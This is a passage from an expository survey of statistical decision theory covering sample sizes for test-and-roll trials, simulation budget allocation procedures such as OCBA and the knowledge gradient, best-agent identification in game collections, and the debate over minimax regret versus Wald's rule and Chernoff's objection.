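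Kawato and Sakaguchi instead ask which sample sizes can be ruled out for every effect and noise level. They find that, with two treatments and approximately normal averages, the clinic should never test more than a third of the patients. The limit comes from the hardest case, a tiny effect. The probability of a wrong pick is then slightly below one half, by an amount proportional to $\sqrt{m}$, so the test's benefit compared with a coin toss is proportional to

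$$(N - m)\sqrt{m} ,$$

which is largest at $m = N/3$. Larger effects need smaller tests. Any test of more than $N/3$ patients has higher regret than a test of exactly $N/3$, whatever the effect. No such comparison rules out the smaller sizes, because each is best for some effect. The clinic needs a prior or some limits on the effect to choose among them.

Rough limits on the effect size help a lot when the population is large. With 20,000 patients, knowing that the effect is between 5% and 20% of the noise (the square root of the sum of the two variances) narrows the range of sample sizes from anything up to 6,667 to between 402 and 2,622.

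They also simulated a programme based on data from an American job-training experiment, in which training raised earnings by an average of \$356 after costs and earnings had a standard deviation of about \$16,000 to \$17,000. For a population of 20,000, the test that minimises regret includes about 5,700 people. Testing a third of the population did about equally well, while testing half raised regret by about 3.5% of what would be lost by giving everyone the worse option. A conventional trial with 80% power to detect this effect in a one-sided 5% test would need about 54,000 people, which is more than the population.

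## Where to spend a limited number of observations

An engineer limited to 1,000 simulation runs must decide how to divide them among the layouts. Giving every layout the same number is simple but can waste runs on layouts that already look unlikely to be best. A better plan gives each run to the layout where it most reduces the expected loss, and which layout that is depends on the loss being used.

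### The value of one more observation

To value an observation, the analyst finds the posterior expected loss of the best pick available now. For each possible result $y$, the analyst also finds the expected loss of the best pick after seeing $y$, then averages these losses over the possible results. The value of the observation is the current expected loss minus this average. It cannot be negative, because the analyst can ignore the result.

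Tuisov (2027), in *Search as Computation Allocation*, works this out for several losses. Under zero-one loss, the value is the expected rise in the highest probability of being best:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i P(i \text{ is best} \mid x, y) \,\big|\, x\big] - \max_i P(i \text{ is best} \mid x) .$$

Under regret, it is the expected rise in the highest posterior mean:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i \mathbb{E}[\theta_i \mid x, y] \,\big|\, x\big] - \max_i \mathbb{E}[\theta_i \mid x] .$$

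Operations researchers call this second quantity the knowledge gradient. An observation does not change the average value of the best option in expectation, so that term cancels. Under squared error, the value of an observation is the expected fall in total posterior variance, which does not depend on which option is ahead.

Suppose a farmer can afford one large trial, which will reveal the true value of one fertiliser exactly. The farmer knows that fertiliser A is worth 10. B is worth 10.1 or 9.9 with equal probability. C is worth 14 with probability 0.1 and 4 otherwise. The posterior means are 10, 10 and 5, and the probabilities of being best are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1.

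| Fertiliser tested | Rise in the highest probability of being best | Rise in the highest posterior mean | Fall in total posterior variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.40 | 9 |

Under zero-one loss, the farmer should test B. The result shows which of the two leaders is better, so the probability of a correct pick doubles from 0.45 to 0.9. Under regret, the farmer should test C. C will probably turn out to be useless, but testing it gains 4 one time in ten, whereas testing B gains 0.1 half the time.

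Testing C is also the best choice under squared error, but only because C's value is so uncertain. If C were worth 9 with probability 0.1 and −1 otherwise, its variance would still be 9, but it could never beat A. Testing C would then not reduce expected regret, but it would still be the best choice under squared error.

Some procedures instead choose the observation that reveals the most bits of information about which option is best. Testing B reveals 0.90 bits here and testing C reveals 0.47, so this criterion selects B, as zero-one loss does. Tuisov proves that, under regret, the most informative observation can have an arbitrarily small fraction of the value of the best one, because the number of bits does not reflect the size of the gaps. But an observation that reveals very little also has little value. If the loss never exceeds $L_{\max}$, the value is at most $L_{\max}\sqrt{I/2}$,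 where $I$ is the information about everything the loss depends on, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

Most real observations are noisy, so they only shift the posterior means a little. If option $i$ has a normal posterior with variance $v_i$ and each observation has noise variance $\sigma^2$, then $m$ more observations will shift its posterior mean by a random amount with standard deviation

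$$s_i = \frac{v_i}{\sqrt{v_i + \sigma^2/m}} .$$

When the posteriors are independent, the value of these observations under regret is $s_i\,\Psi(g_i/s_i)$. Here $g_i$ is the distance between option $i$'s posterior mean and the highest posterior mean among the other options, and $\Psi(z) = \phi(z) - z\,\Phi(-z)$ as before.

Looking only one observation ahead can wrongly suggest that an option needs no more testing. Suppose A and B have posterior means of 10 and 9.95, both with variance 0.01, and the noise variance is 1. One more observation of B would have to be extremely unusual to lift its mean above A's, so it raises the expected value of the final choice by less than a billionth of a unit. A thousand more observations of B would raise it by about 0.018, some 40 million times as much.

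### Procedures built on each loss

Calculating the best way to allocate all the observations is usually too hard, so researchers use approximations. Chick and Inoue proposed two in *New Two-Stage and Sequential Procedures for Selecting the Best Simulated System* (2001). The 0-1 procedure is designed to reduce the probability of a wrong pick, and LL, for "linear loss", is designed to reduce expected regret. They follow the same steps except for one formula.

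1. Take a small first sample of every option.
2. Compute the sample means and variances, and call the option with the highest sample mean the leader.
3. For each rival $i$, compute the standard error $S_i$ of the difference between its sample mean and the leader's, and divide the difference by $S_i$ to get $z_i$.
4. Give each rival a weight $w_i$ that depends on the loss, and give the leader the sum of its rivals' weights.
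5. Add the next batch to the observations taken so far, and divide this total among the options in proportion to $\sigma_i\sqrt{w_i}$, where $\sigma_i$ is the estimated noise of option $i$. An option that already has more than its share gets nothing from the batch, and the others divide it.
6. Take the batch, update the estimates and return to step 2. When sampling ends, pick the option with the highest sample mean.

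In large samples, the weights are

$$w_i^{\text{0-1}} = \frac{z_i\,\phi(z_i)}{S_i^2}, \qquad w_i^{\text{LL}} = \frac{\phi(z_i)}{S_i} .$$

Each weight measures how quickly the loss from wrongly preferring the leader to rival $i$ falls as the variance of their difference shrinks. The 0-1 weight grows faster as $S_i$ falls, so the 0-1 procedure keeps sampling rivals that are close to the leader and already well measured.

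Suppose options A and B have had 200 observations each, with a noise standard deviation of 1, and C has had 400, with a noise standard deviation of 20. A leads B by 0.1 with a standard error of 0.1, and leads C by 1 with a standard error of 1. B and C each have about a 16% chance of being better than A, but wrongly choosing A over C would typically lose about ten times as much as wrongly choosing A over B. Given 800 more observations, the 0-1 procedure allocates about 200 each to A and B and 400 to C, while the linear-loss procedure (LL) allocates all 800 to C.

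A third procedure, optimal computing budget allocation (OCBA), dates from 1996. After the first sample, it calculates how a few more observations of each option would change the probability of correct selection if all the sample means stayed the same and only the standard errors shrank. It approximates this probability by $\prod_i \Phi(z_i)$, with one factor for each rival, and gives the observations to the option that would raise the product most. Then it updates the sample means and standard errors and repeats.

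He, Chick and Chen, in *The Opportunity Cost and OCBA Selection Procedures in Ordinal Optimization*, built a version for regret. It follows the same steps but tries to minimise

$$\sum_i S_i\,\Psi(z_i),$$

the sum of the expected regrets from comparing the leader with each rival. As in Chick's two-stage procedure, this sum is an upper bound on the expected regret. Unlike the knowledge gradient, both versions of OCBA give some credit to an observation that could not change the pick, because it still makes the analyst more certain.

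He and colleagues tested these procedures on ten options with equally spaced true values. In one problem all options were equally noisy, and in another the worse options were noisier. The table gives the total number of observations each procedure needed.

| Problem and target | Equal shares | OCBA | OCBA for regret | LL | 0-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal noise, 99% correct | 3,930 | 990 | 1,060 | 1,020 | 1,280 |
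| Equal noise, expected regret 0.015 | 3,420 | 990 | 930 | 910 | 1,180 |
| Worse options noisier, 99% correct | over 5,000 | 2,150 | 1,920 | 2,060 | 4,120 |
| Worse options noisier, expected regret 0.065 | over 5,000 | 2,300 | 1,920 | 1,900 | 4,210 |

Dividing the observations unequally saved far more than choosing the right loss. With equal noise, each version of OCBA was slightly better on its own target, but with unequal noise the regret version was better on both. The 0-1 procedure did clearly worse than LL, but He and colleagues attribute this to an extra approximation in its derivation, so comparing those two columns does not isolate the effect of the loss.

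### Why the difference fades as the budget grows

The two versions of OCBA perform alike partly because the probability of a wrong pick and the expected regret fall at the same exponential rate when the true values are fixed. The equal rates follow from the earlier bounds in terms of the smallest and largest gaps. Glynn and Juneja (2004), in *A Large Deviations Perspective on Ordinal Optimization*, derived the rate for the probability of a wrong pick.

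Suppose the analyst takes $n$ observations in total and gives option $i$ a share $p_i$ of them. With normal errors, the difference between the sample means of the best option $b$ and a rival $j$ has variance $(\sigma_b^2/p_b + \sigma_j^2/p_j)/n$. The probability that $j$ comes out ahead of $b$ therefore falls roughly as $e^{-nG_j}$, where

$$G_j = \frac{(\theta_b - \theta_j)^2}{2\,(\sigma_b^2/p_b + \sigma_j^2/p_j)} .$$

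The rival with the smallest $G_j$ soon accounts for nearly all the mistakes, because the probability of mistaking any other rival for the best option falls faster. The probability of a wrong pick therefore falls at the rate $\min_j G_j$.

Expected regret multiplies each of these probabilities by a gap. A gap 40 times as large multiplies the regret from that mistake by 40, or $e^{3.7}$, which about $3.7/G_j$ extra observations cancel out. The number of extra observations doesn't depend on the budget, so it hardly matters when $n$ is large.

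Suppose fertilisers A, B and C are worth 10, 9.9 and 6, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and each gets an equal share of the observations. The rates are then 0.0008 for B and 1.33 for C. After only ten observations of each, the chance that C's sample mean beats A's is less than one in a billion billion. From then on, practically every mistake is to pick B, so the expected regret is about 0.1 times the error probability, and anything that reduces one also reduces the other.

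To make the error probability fall as fast as possible, the analyst should choose the shares so that $G_j$ is the same for every rival and

$$p_b = \sigma_b \sqrt{\sum_{j \ne b} \frac{p_j^2}{\sigma_j^2}} .$$

When the best option's share is much larger than any rival's, each rival's share is roughly proportional to $\sigma_j^2/(\theta_b - \theta_j)^2$, a rule already proposed in OCBA. In the fertiliser example, A and B should each get almost half of the observations, and C only about one in 6,400. The rate is then 50% higher than with equal shares.

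Gao, Chen and Shi (2017) proved in *A New Budget Allocation Framework for the Expected Opportunity Cost* that dividing the budget to minimise expected regret is asymptotically equivalent to dividing it to maximise the probability of correct selection. They suggest this partly explains why procedures based on the two losses had performed so similarly in tests.

These results assume the analyst knows the best shares from the start. Real procedures have to estimate them from the data, which can make the error probability fall much more slowly. Wu and Zhou, in *Analyzing and provably improving fixed budget ranking and selection algorithms* (2018), studied OCBA with a first sample whose size does not grow with the budget. The shares still converge to the best ones, but the error probability falls no faster than a power of the budget. If an option's first few observations are close together by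 chance, its estimated variance is tiny, and the procedure may hardly sample it again for a long time.

*Large Deviations in Ranking and Selection* (2026) discusses this difference between dividing observations in the right shares and choosing the best option. It cites a similar warning from Chen and Ryzhov, who had shown that a procedure based on the expected improvement from each observation can also reach the best shares.

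The formula for $G_j$ can also give a poor allocation when the data are far from normal. One of Glynn and Juneja's examples amounts to choosing among drugs that work for 8%, 1% and 1% of patients. The best drug should get 49% of the observations, but the normal formula gives it 66%. Averaging the observations in batches, a common way to make data look normal, does not fix this.

### A large comparison of procedures

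Theory about large budgets gives little guidance on which procedure to use for a few hundred observations. Branke, Chick and Schmidt's *Selecting a Selection Procedure* (2007) compared 19 procedures, extending the tests they reported in 2005. Eighteen of these combined one of six ways of allocating observations with one of three stopping rules, and the other was an existing procedure called KN++. They ran each procedure 100,000 times for nearly every setting.

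Branke and colleagues used three kinds of problem. In a slippage problem, all the other options have the same true value, a fixed distance below the best. In the second kind, the true values are equally spaced. In the third, the computer draws the true values and the noise levels at random, which they consider closer to practice.

LL and the regret version of OCBA were among the most efficient allocations whichever stopping rule they used. Equal shares were best with two equally noisy options, where they are optimal in theory, but worst with ten options in a slippage problem. In that problem, the original OCBA did about as well as its regret version. The 0-1 procedure generally did worse on random problems. Branke and colleagues attribute this to its cruder approximations and its tendency to waste observations on two nearly equal options, as one would expect from the weights above.

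The stopping rule mattered more than the allocation on random problems. The simplest rule stops after a fixed number of observations. The other two adapt to the data. One stops when the estimated probability of good selection (the probability of correct selection if the tolerance is zero) reaches a target, and the other stops when the bound on expected regret falls below a target.

Branke and colleagues found that the regret rule needed fewer observations than the correct-selection rule on the slippage and equally spaced problems, even when they scored the results by the probability of correct selection. The correct-selection rule did even worse on random problems. These sometimes contain near ties, so the analyst has to set a tolerance above zero.

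With a suitable tolerance, the good-selection rule could beat the regret rule on random problems, even when the rules were scored by expected regret. The regret rule stops once expected regret reaches a cap, whether or not another observation would be worth taking, so it is not guaranteed to achieve the lowest regret for a given average number of observations.

However, the analyst has to choose the tolerance beforehand. The actual regret did not follow the tolerance multiplied by the allowed error probability, which seems a natural way to predict it. In 2005, Branke and colleagues had already doubted whether the advantage was useful in practice until someone found a way to set the tolerance. The regret rule has only one number to set, and on random problems its regret was close to the analyst's target. It was much less accurate on the slippage and equally spaced problems.

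One test measured each improvement's contribution separately, using random problems with five options and a target expected regret of 0.01.

| Procedure | Average number of observations |
|---|---|
| Equal shares, fixed budget | 291 |
| OCBA for regret, fixed budget | 164 |
| OCBA for regret, regret stopping rule | 94 |
| The same, with prior information about the options | 79 |

KN++ is an indifference-zone procedure that samples all surviving options equally and drops those that fall too far behind. It was very efficient with two options and similar noise levels, but it often took far more observations than its target required. With 50 options, a tolerance of 0.1 and a 99% target for good selection, it used 5,845 observations on average, while OCBA for regret with the good-selection rule used 803. However, KN++ was the only procedure in the comparison with a proven guarantee of correct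 selection, though only in the limit as the tolerance shrinks to zero.

Chick had helped design both LL and the regret version of OCBA, and the first set of random problems resembled the prior these procedures assume. The researchers therefore added a second set, drawn from a different distribution. LL and OCBA for regret still did well, but KN++ was somewhat more efficient when several options were nearly as good as the best. When the payoff is economic, Branke and colleagues recommend LL and OCBA for regret with the regret stopping rule. They also recommend at least six initial observations per option, because a smaller first sample can make a procedure stop too soon.

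### Dividing a budget among many selection problems

The choice of loss function can matter more when one budget is shared across many selection problems, because some may contain near ties that are not worth resolving. *Best Agent Identification for General Game Playing* (Stephenson, Newcombe and colleagues, 2026) examines how to find the best game-playing program, or agent, for each game in a large collection. The tests used 108 video games with 27 agents, and 1,085 board games and puzzles with up to 29 agents. An agent's true value was its average result, from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win.

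The regret change potential method keeps a confidence interval for each agent in each game. For an agent that is behind, it computes how far the top of the interval lies above the current leader's average. For the leader, it computes how far the bottom of the interval lies below the leader's own average. The next trial goes to the agent and game with the largest distance, which is roughly where a surprise would change the regret most.

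Stephenson and colleagues compared it with earlier methods, giving each method 50,000 trials after one initial trial of each agent on each game. They drew the results from millions of stored playthroughs, so they knew which agents were best. The table shows how much lower the new method's average regret and error rate were than those of UCB-E, which was generally the next best method. UCB-E gives each game the same number of trials and, within a game, favours agents whose value could plausibly be high.

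| Collection | Reduction in regret | Reduction in error probability |
|---|---|---|
| Video games, all levels | 35.7% | 10.4% |
| Video games, first level only | 47.3% | 20.2% |
| Board games and puzzles | 35.5% | 10.7% |

Stephenson and colleagues credit much of the gain to targeting regret, since many earlier methods use trials to look for the best agent among several that nearly always win. It takes about 2,700 trials of each agent to tell a 99% win rate from a 98.5% one and be right 95% of the time, and the better agent wins only one more game in 200. Telling 70% from 40% takes about 14 trials of each, and the better agent wins 60 more games in 200. Several agents were exactly tied for best in about a quarter of the video games and a third of the board games and puzzles.

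The difference from UCB-E is also partly due to the freedom to move trials between games. Stephenson and colleagues measured this effect by testing a version of their method that gave every game the same number of trials. On the board games and puzzles, moving trials between games lowered average regret by 17.6%. But the equal version was better at identifying the best agent, because the original method, which is based on regret, stops testing games in which its current choice is already close to the best. The equal version would therefore suit a researcher who needs to identify the best agent in every game.

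### Low regret while sampling can hurt the final pick

UCB-E did best at its lowest exploration setting, where it is the same as a standard method for keeping cumulative regret low. This may seem surprising, since Bubeck and colleagues proved that low cumulative regret limits how low simple regret can be.

The formula for $G_j$ helps explain the limit. A player must rarely try poor options to keep cumulative regret low. In the classic bandit problem with two options, normal noise and a gap of $\Delta$, the best methods try the worse option only about $2\sigma^2 \ln n/\Delta^2$ times in $n$ trials. With so few observations of the worse option, the probability of recommending it falls roughly as $1/n$ instead of exponentially.

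Suppose two options' mean rewards differ by 0.5, the noise standard deviation is 1, and there are 1,000 trials. If the player tries the worse option 55 times, the cumulative regret is about 28 and the chance of recommending the wrong option is about 1 in 6,000. If they split the trials equally, the cumulative regret rises to 250, but the chance of a wrong recommendation falls to about 1 in a million billion.

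*Pure Exploration for Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (2008), a version of the paper by Bubeck and colleagues, treats dividing trials equally among the options as a good benchmark when the number of trials is large. But with a small or moderate number, some methods designed for low cumulative regret gave a better final pick, both in theory and in simulations. Equal division uses most of a small number of trials on clearly poor options, while a method that favours promising options gives more information about the ones that could be best. In the video game tests, equal division would have given each agent only about 17 trials per game.

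Methods designed for the final pick can also avoid wasting trials on poor options. Successive rejects, for example, drops the worst remaining option at the end of each round. According to *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, its simple regret with $K$ options is of order

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{c\,n}{H \ln K}\right), \qquad H = \sum_{i \ne b} \frac{1}{\Delta_i^2},$$

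where $\Delta_i$ is the gap of option $i$ and $c$ is a constant. In the fertiliser example, B contributes 100 to $H$ and C contributes 0.06, so C adds almost nothing to the difficulty of the problem.

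## Arguments for measuring a choice by its regret, and objections

Simulations can compare procedures by their regret or by how often they pick the wrong option, but they can't show which measure a decision maker should care about. The main argument for regret comes from expected utility theory, the standard theory of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain.

### Regret and expected utility

A utility is a number for how much a person wants an outcome, scaled so that the person ranks gambles by their average utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that such numbers exist for anyone whose preferences among gambles meet a few consistency conditions. Savage's *Foundations of Statistics* adds conditions under which a person also acts as if they assigned probabilities to unknown facts.

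If each true value $\theta_i$ is the expected utility of option $i$, the option with the highest posterior mean has both the lowest expected regret, as shown earlier, and the highest expected utility. Lim and Park (2026) make the same point about whole decision rules averaged over a prior in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*. Someone who has a prior and chooses by expected utility therefore already minimises expected regret.

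Under zero-one loss, the loss from a pick depends on which other options are on the list. Suppose three states of the world are equally likely and three fertilisers have these utilities.

| Fertiliser | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

If only A and B are for sale, a farmer who minimises expected zero-one loss picks A, which is better in two states out of three. For the same reason, the farmer picks B over C, and C over A. If this farmer owns A, they would pay a small fee to swap it for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A, ending up with the original fertiliser and three fees poorer. A farmer who foresaw all three offers could refuse the first. A farmer who minimises expected regret would never pay to swap, even without that foresight, because each fertiliser has an average utility of 2.

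### What the argument assumes

Regret measures the loss from a choice only if the true values are utilities or rise in proportion to them. Yields, test scores and survival times often do not. Ten more points on a reading test may matter far more to a child who scores 40 than to one who scores 80, but regret measured in points treats the two gains alike.

Measuring a choice by its regret also assumes that only the payoff of that choice matters. In a test-and-roll experiment, the test itself can harm patients, and the regret of the final pick leaves out that harm. A farmer who will choose again next year also learns from this year's pick, so it can make sense to try an uncertain fertiliser even if another has a higher expected utility this year.

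Finally, the utilities must already include the person's attitude to risk. Suppose a graduate can take a job that pays €50,000 or join a start-up that will pay €120,000 with probability 0.5 and nothing otherwise. In euros, the expected regret is €35,000 for the job and €25,000 for the start-up, so minimising expected regret favours the start-up. If the graduate's utility is the square root of income, the job has a utility of 224 and the start-up has an expected utility of 173. The expected regrets are then 61 for the job and 112 for the start-up, which favours the job. The graduate's fear of ending up with nothing can therefore be represented in the payoffs without changing the loss function.

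Expected regret in units of yield also doesn't reflect whether a risk averages out across plots or affects them all at once. Suppose one fertiliser yields 12 on a random half of plots and 0 on the rest, while another has an equal chance of yielding 12 on every plot or 0 on every plot. Both average 6, so they have the same expected regret. However, a farmer with hundreds of plots can count on about 6 per plot from the first but may lose the whole harvest with the second. To take this into account, the farmer has to convert the total harvest into utility before computing regret.

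Some people reject expected utility itself. Daniel Ellsberg showed in 1961 that many prefer a bet with known odds to one with unknown odds, in a pattern that no single set of probabilities can explain. They may think this preference is reasonable when the odds are unknown.

### Choosing without a prior

The argument above also needs a prior. Manski and Tetenov find the Bayesian approach compelling for someone with a credible prior, but they think many decision makers lack one, since statisticians still disagree about how to choose a prior for a clinical trial.

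Without a prior, minimizing regret and maximizing payoff can lead to different choices. Under a single prior, the average value of the best option is the same whichever option is chosen, so it cancels when options are compared. It doesn't cancel in a worst-case analysis, which compares different states of the world, because the value of the best option varies between them. Minimax regret therefore needs its own defence, which begins with the faults of its main rival, Wald's maximin rule. Maximin chooses the decision rule whose lowest expected payoff over all possible states is highest.

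Savage called Wald's rule "ultrapessimistic" in 1951, and warned that it can lead people to act as if they knew nothing, however much evidence they have. Manski gives an example in *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice*. A standard treatment works for a known share of patients, say 50%, and doctors try a new one on a sample. Never adopting the new treatment guarantees a success rate of 50%. Any sensible rule that sometimes adopts it has an expected success rate below 50% if the new treatment is slightly worse, because a misleading sample could make it look better. Wald's rule therefore never adopts the new treatment, even if it works for every patient in the sample.

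Wald's rule looks worse once the amounts at stake are compared. Suppose the old treatment cures 50% of patients, and doctors adopt the new one only if it cures 100 patients out of 100. If the new treatment's true success rate is 49.5%, they will adopt it by mistake less than once in $10^{30}$ trials, which lowers the expected success rate by about $10^{-33}$. If its true success rate is 100%, they will double the number of cures. Under Wald's rule, never adopting is still the better policy. Minimax regret takes both the tiny loss and the large gain into account, and in this problem it comes close to picking whichever treatment has the higher observed success rate.

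When the effects of both treatments are unknown, Wald's rule can be no help in choosing between them. If both might fail for everyone, every decision rule has the same worst-case payoff. Guggenberger and colleagues give this as the reason researchers often turn to minimax regret.

Wald's rule also ignores how much payoff is given up to improve the worst case. *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* (Puppe and Schlag 2006) gives an example in which action A pays 0 in the first state and 20 in the second, while action B pays 1 and 10. Wald's rule picks B, which pays 1 more than A in the first state but 10 less in the second. The largest regret is 1 for A and 10 for B, so minimax regret picks A. If B paid 19.5 instead of 10 in the second state, minimax regret would pick B, because its largest regret would be only 0.5.

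Minimax regret can also ignore the data. Manski describes a 2009 result by Stoye about patients who differ in a continuous characteristic, such as weight. If nothing limits how the effect of treatment varies with weight, the minimax-regret rule disregards the trial. Practically no patient in the trial has exactly the same weight as the next patient, so without some assumption about how similar patients respond, the trial gives no information about that patient. Disregarding the trial here is easier to defend than ignoring 100 cures out of 100, and doctors can avoid it by assuming that people of nearly the same weight respond in nearly the same way.

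### Chernoff's objection

Herman Chernoff raised the best-known objection to minimax regret in 1954. Suppose the world is in one of two states, and options A and B have the payoffs below. An option's largest regret is the most it falls short of the best listed option in either state.

| Option | Payoff in state 1 | Payoff in state 2 | Largest regret, A and B on the list | Largest regret, with C added |
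|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 6 | 12 |
| B | 6 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| C | 12 | 0 | | 10 |

With only A and B available, minimax regret picks A. Adding C makes it pick B, even though the decision maker does not want C. C raises the best payoff in state 1 from 6 to 12, which adds 6 to the regret of both A and B there. A's largest regret was already in state 1, so it rises from 6 to 12, while B's largest regret is still 8, in state 2.

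This breaks the principle of independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the ranking of two options to stay the same when a third becomes available. Chernoff called the objection "very serious" because an undesirable option should not affect the choice among the others.

*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) proves that any option that is best in at least one state can be made the minimax-regret choice by adding a suitable new option. Adding one that pays 1,000 in state 1 and −2,000 in state 2 gives A a largest regret of 1,000 and B a largest regret of 994, so B becomes the minimax-regret choice. Adding one that pays −2,000 in state 1 and 1,000 in state 2 makes it A instead. A lobbyist who can add absurd proposals to a shortlist could therefore decide which serious proposal is chosen.

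Expected regret under a fixed prior escapes the objection. Suppose the two states are equally likely.

| Option | Expected payoff | Expected regret, A and B on the list | Expected regret, with C added |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| C | 6 | | 5 |

Adding C raises the expected regret of A and B by the same amount, 3, so A stays ahead of B by 1. The decision maker now picks C, because it has the highest expected payoff, but would go back to A if C were removed. The same holds for any other fixed prior, since a new option changes only the benchmark, which every option shares. Under zero-one loss, adding an option can change the ranking of the existing ones even with a prior, as in the example of the nearly identical fertilisers.

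Defenders of minimax regret reply that C is relevant to anyone who wants to stay close to the best achievable result, because it shows that a payoff of 12 is possible in state 1. *Maximin Safety* (2015) points out that a new option cannot change how minimax regret ranks the existing options if it is worse than one of them in every state. Minimax regret therefore avoids the decoy effect, where shoppers switch to a product because the shop puts a clearly inferior version next to it.

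Amartya Sen argued in 1993 that breaking an axiom of this kind is not a fault in itself, and that the context of the decision matters. Manski asks instead how much welfare the decision maker loses by breaking it. If only one option minimises the largest regret, no other available option is at least as good in every state and better in some, so the decision maker never picks one that is clearly inferior.

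That reply depends on whether randomised choices count as available. A coin toss between A and C has an expected payoff of 6 in state 1 and 5 in state 2, while B pays 6 and 2, so the coin toss's expected payoff is never lower than B's. If randomising is allowed, minimax regret picks A with probability 5/11 and C with probability 6/11, and never picks B. But randomising does not remove Chernoff's objection. With only A and B, the criterion picks A with probability 4/7. If someone adds an option that pays 7 in state 1 and −100 in state 2, the probability of picking A falls to 1/2, although the criterion never picks the new option.

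### What the axioms settle

Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951, published as a book chapter in 1954) compared criteria for choosing without probabilities by listing properties a criterion might have. Puppe and Schlag restate the list. Wald's rule and minimax regret share some of these properties. Both rank all the options consistently, ignore the labels of the options and states, and prefer an option that is better in every state. Splitting a state into two with identical payoffs doesn't change either rule's ranking.

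Wald's rule satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives in full, while minimax regret satisfies it only if the new option is never the single best in any state. Minimax regret does better when part of the outcome is outside the decision maker's control. Suppose A gives 0 in state 1 and 10 in state 2, while B gives 6 and 2. Wald's rule picks B, whose worst payoff is 2 against 0 for A. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the choice counts, and if it does not, the person gets 20 in state 1 and 0 in state 2. The average payoffs become 10 and 5 for A, and 13 and 1 for B, so Wald's rule switches to A, whose worst payoff is 5 against 1 for B. Minimax regret picks A both times, because the coin toss halves every regret.

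No criterion has all these properties in full. In Puppe and Schlag's version of the theorem, Wald's rule is the only criterion that meets the common requirements, satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, and ignores a risk that is the same in every state. But Wald's rule fails the coin-toss test above.

Chernoff's own list of requirements led to a similar problem. With one requirement dropped, the only criterion left was to treat all the states as equally likely, and the choice it recommends can depend on how someone divides up the states. Suppose the states are "rain" and "no rain". A has payoffs of 0 and 10, which average 5, and B has payoffs of 6 and 2, which average 4. If someone splits "rain" into "morning rain" and "afternoon rain" with the same payoffs, A's average falls to 3.3 and B's rises to 4.7.

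A person can avoid this by dropping the requirement to ignore the labels of the states and using probabilities they believe. According to *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013), Anscombe and Aumann showed that a standard set of axioms, including the coin-toss property and a ranking that does not change with the list of options, leads to expected utility under one prior. Someone who finds Chernoff's objection decisive and wants the coin-toss property therefore needs a prior. With a prior, minimising expected regret is the same as maximising expected utility, so Chernoff's objection is a reason to adopt a prior rather than to give up regret.

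If adding an option changes a person's choice among the others, Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, takes this as evidence of ambiguity, meaning that the person has no single set of probabilities in mind. In a separate article, Stoye (2011) gives a common set of axioms for comparing the Bayesian criterion with criteria that don't use a prior. Nordbrock (1974), in *A Rational Decision Criterion, the Iterated Minimax Regret Criterion*, lists eight desirable properties. None of the usual criteria has all eight. A modified form of minimax regret does, but only in certain decision problems.

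Hayashi (2008), in *Regret aversion and opportunity dependence*, gives axioms for people who anticipate regret but have some idea of how likely the states are. One special case is minimax regret with several priors, where a person considers a range of probabilities and minimises the largest expected regret over that range. Suppose the person thinks the probability of state 1 is between 0.3 and 0.5. With A and B on the list, the largest expected regrets are 3 for A and 5.6 for B. With C added, they are 6 for A, 7.4 for B and 7 for C, so the person picks A both times. In this example, even a vague idea of the probabilities is enough to prevent the switch to B.

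The axioms also assume that payoffs in different states can be compared. Suppose every possible payoff in a recession is lower than every payoff in a boom. Puppe and Schlag show that Milnor's axioms then no longer single out Wald's rule, since a firm could ignore the recession and still satisfy them. The axioms don't single out minimax regret in that case either. The theorems hold if the ranges of payoffs overlap.

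### Rules that look wrong once the data are in

A person who minimises expected regret under a prior would choose the same response to the data before and after seeing it. Someone using minimax regret may want to change that response once they see the data. Lim and Park trace this to the least favourable prior, the probabilities that nature, the imaginary opponent, would choose for the states. The minimax-regret rule is the best response to this prior.

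These probabilities depend on the list of options. Nature's probability for state 1 is 4/7 when the list contains A and B, and 5/11 when C is added. A real person's beliefs about the world would not change because another option was added. Lim and Park therefore suggest checking, after seeing the data, whether the rule's recommendation still seems reasonable.

Lim and Park apply the test to an experiment with 500 men in Saudi Arabia. Researchers had told a random half how many other men privately support women working outside the home, which most had underestimated. The men could then sign their wives up for a job-matching service. About 32% of the informed men did so, compared with 23.5% of the others. Lim and Park imagine a policymaker who must decide, for each subgroup, whether to provide the information.

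In one subgroup, 7 of 30 informed men signed up, compared with 1 of 16 uninformed men. The one-sided p-value is 0.041, so even a test at the 5% level would lead to providing the information. The minimax-regret rule chooses the treatment with the larger value of successes minus failures. This is $7 - 23 = -16$ for the information and $1 - 15 = -14$ for no information, so the rule withholds the information. When most people fail to sign up under either treatment, the rule favours the treatment that fewer people received. Lim and Park found 18 subgroups in which it withheld the information although a significance test at the 5% or 10% level would have provided it.

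They prefer to use the data first and apply minimax regret only to the effects that remain plausible. The 95% confidence interval for the effect in this subgroup runs from −0.02 to 0.36. The largest regret within that interval is 0.02 for providing the information and 0.36 for withholding it, so the policymaker should provide it. With two treatments and a symmetric interval, this rule always selects the treatment with the higher sample mean.

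Some Bayesians also object to averaging over data that were never observed. The statistician James Berger wrote that this looks "rather bizarre" from their point of view. Manski replies that anyone designing an experiment must do this, because the data do not exist yet. His reply justifies using worst-case regret to choose a sample size, but not sticking to a rule that looks wrong once the results are in.

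### Squaring the regret

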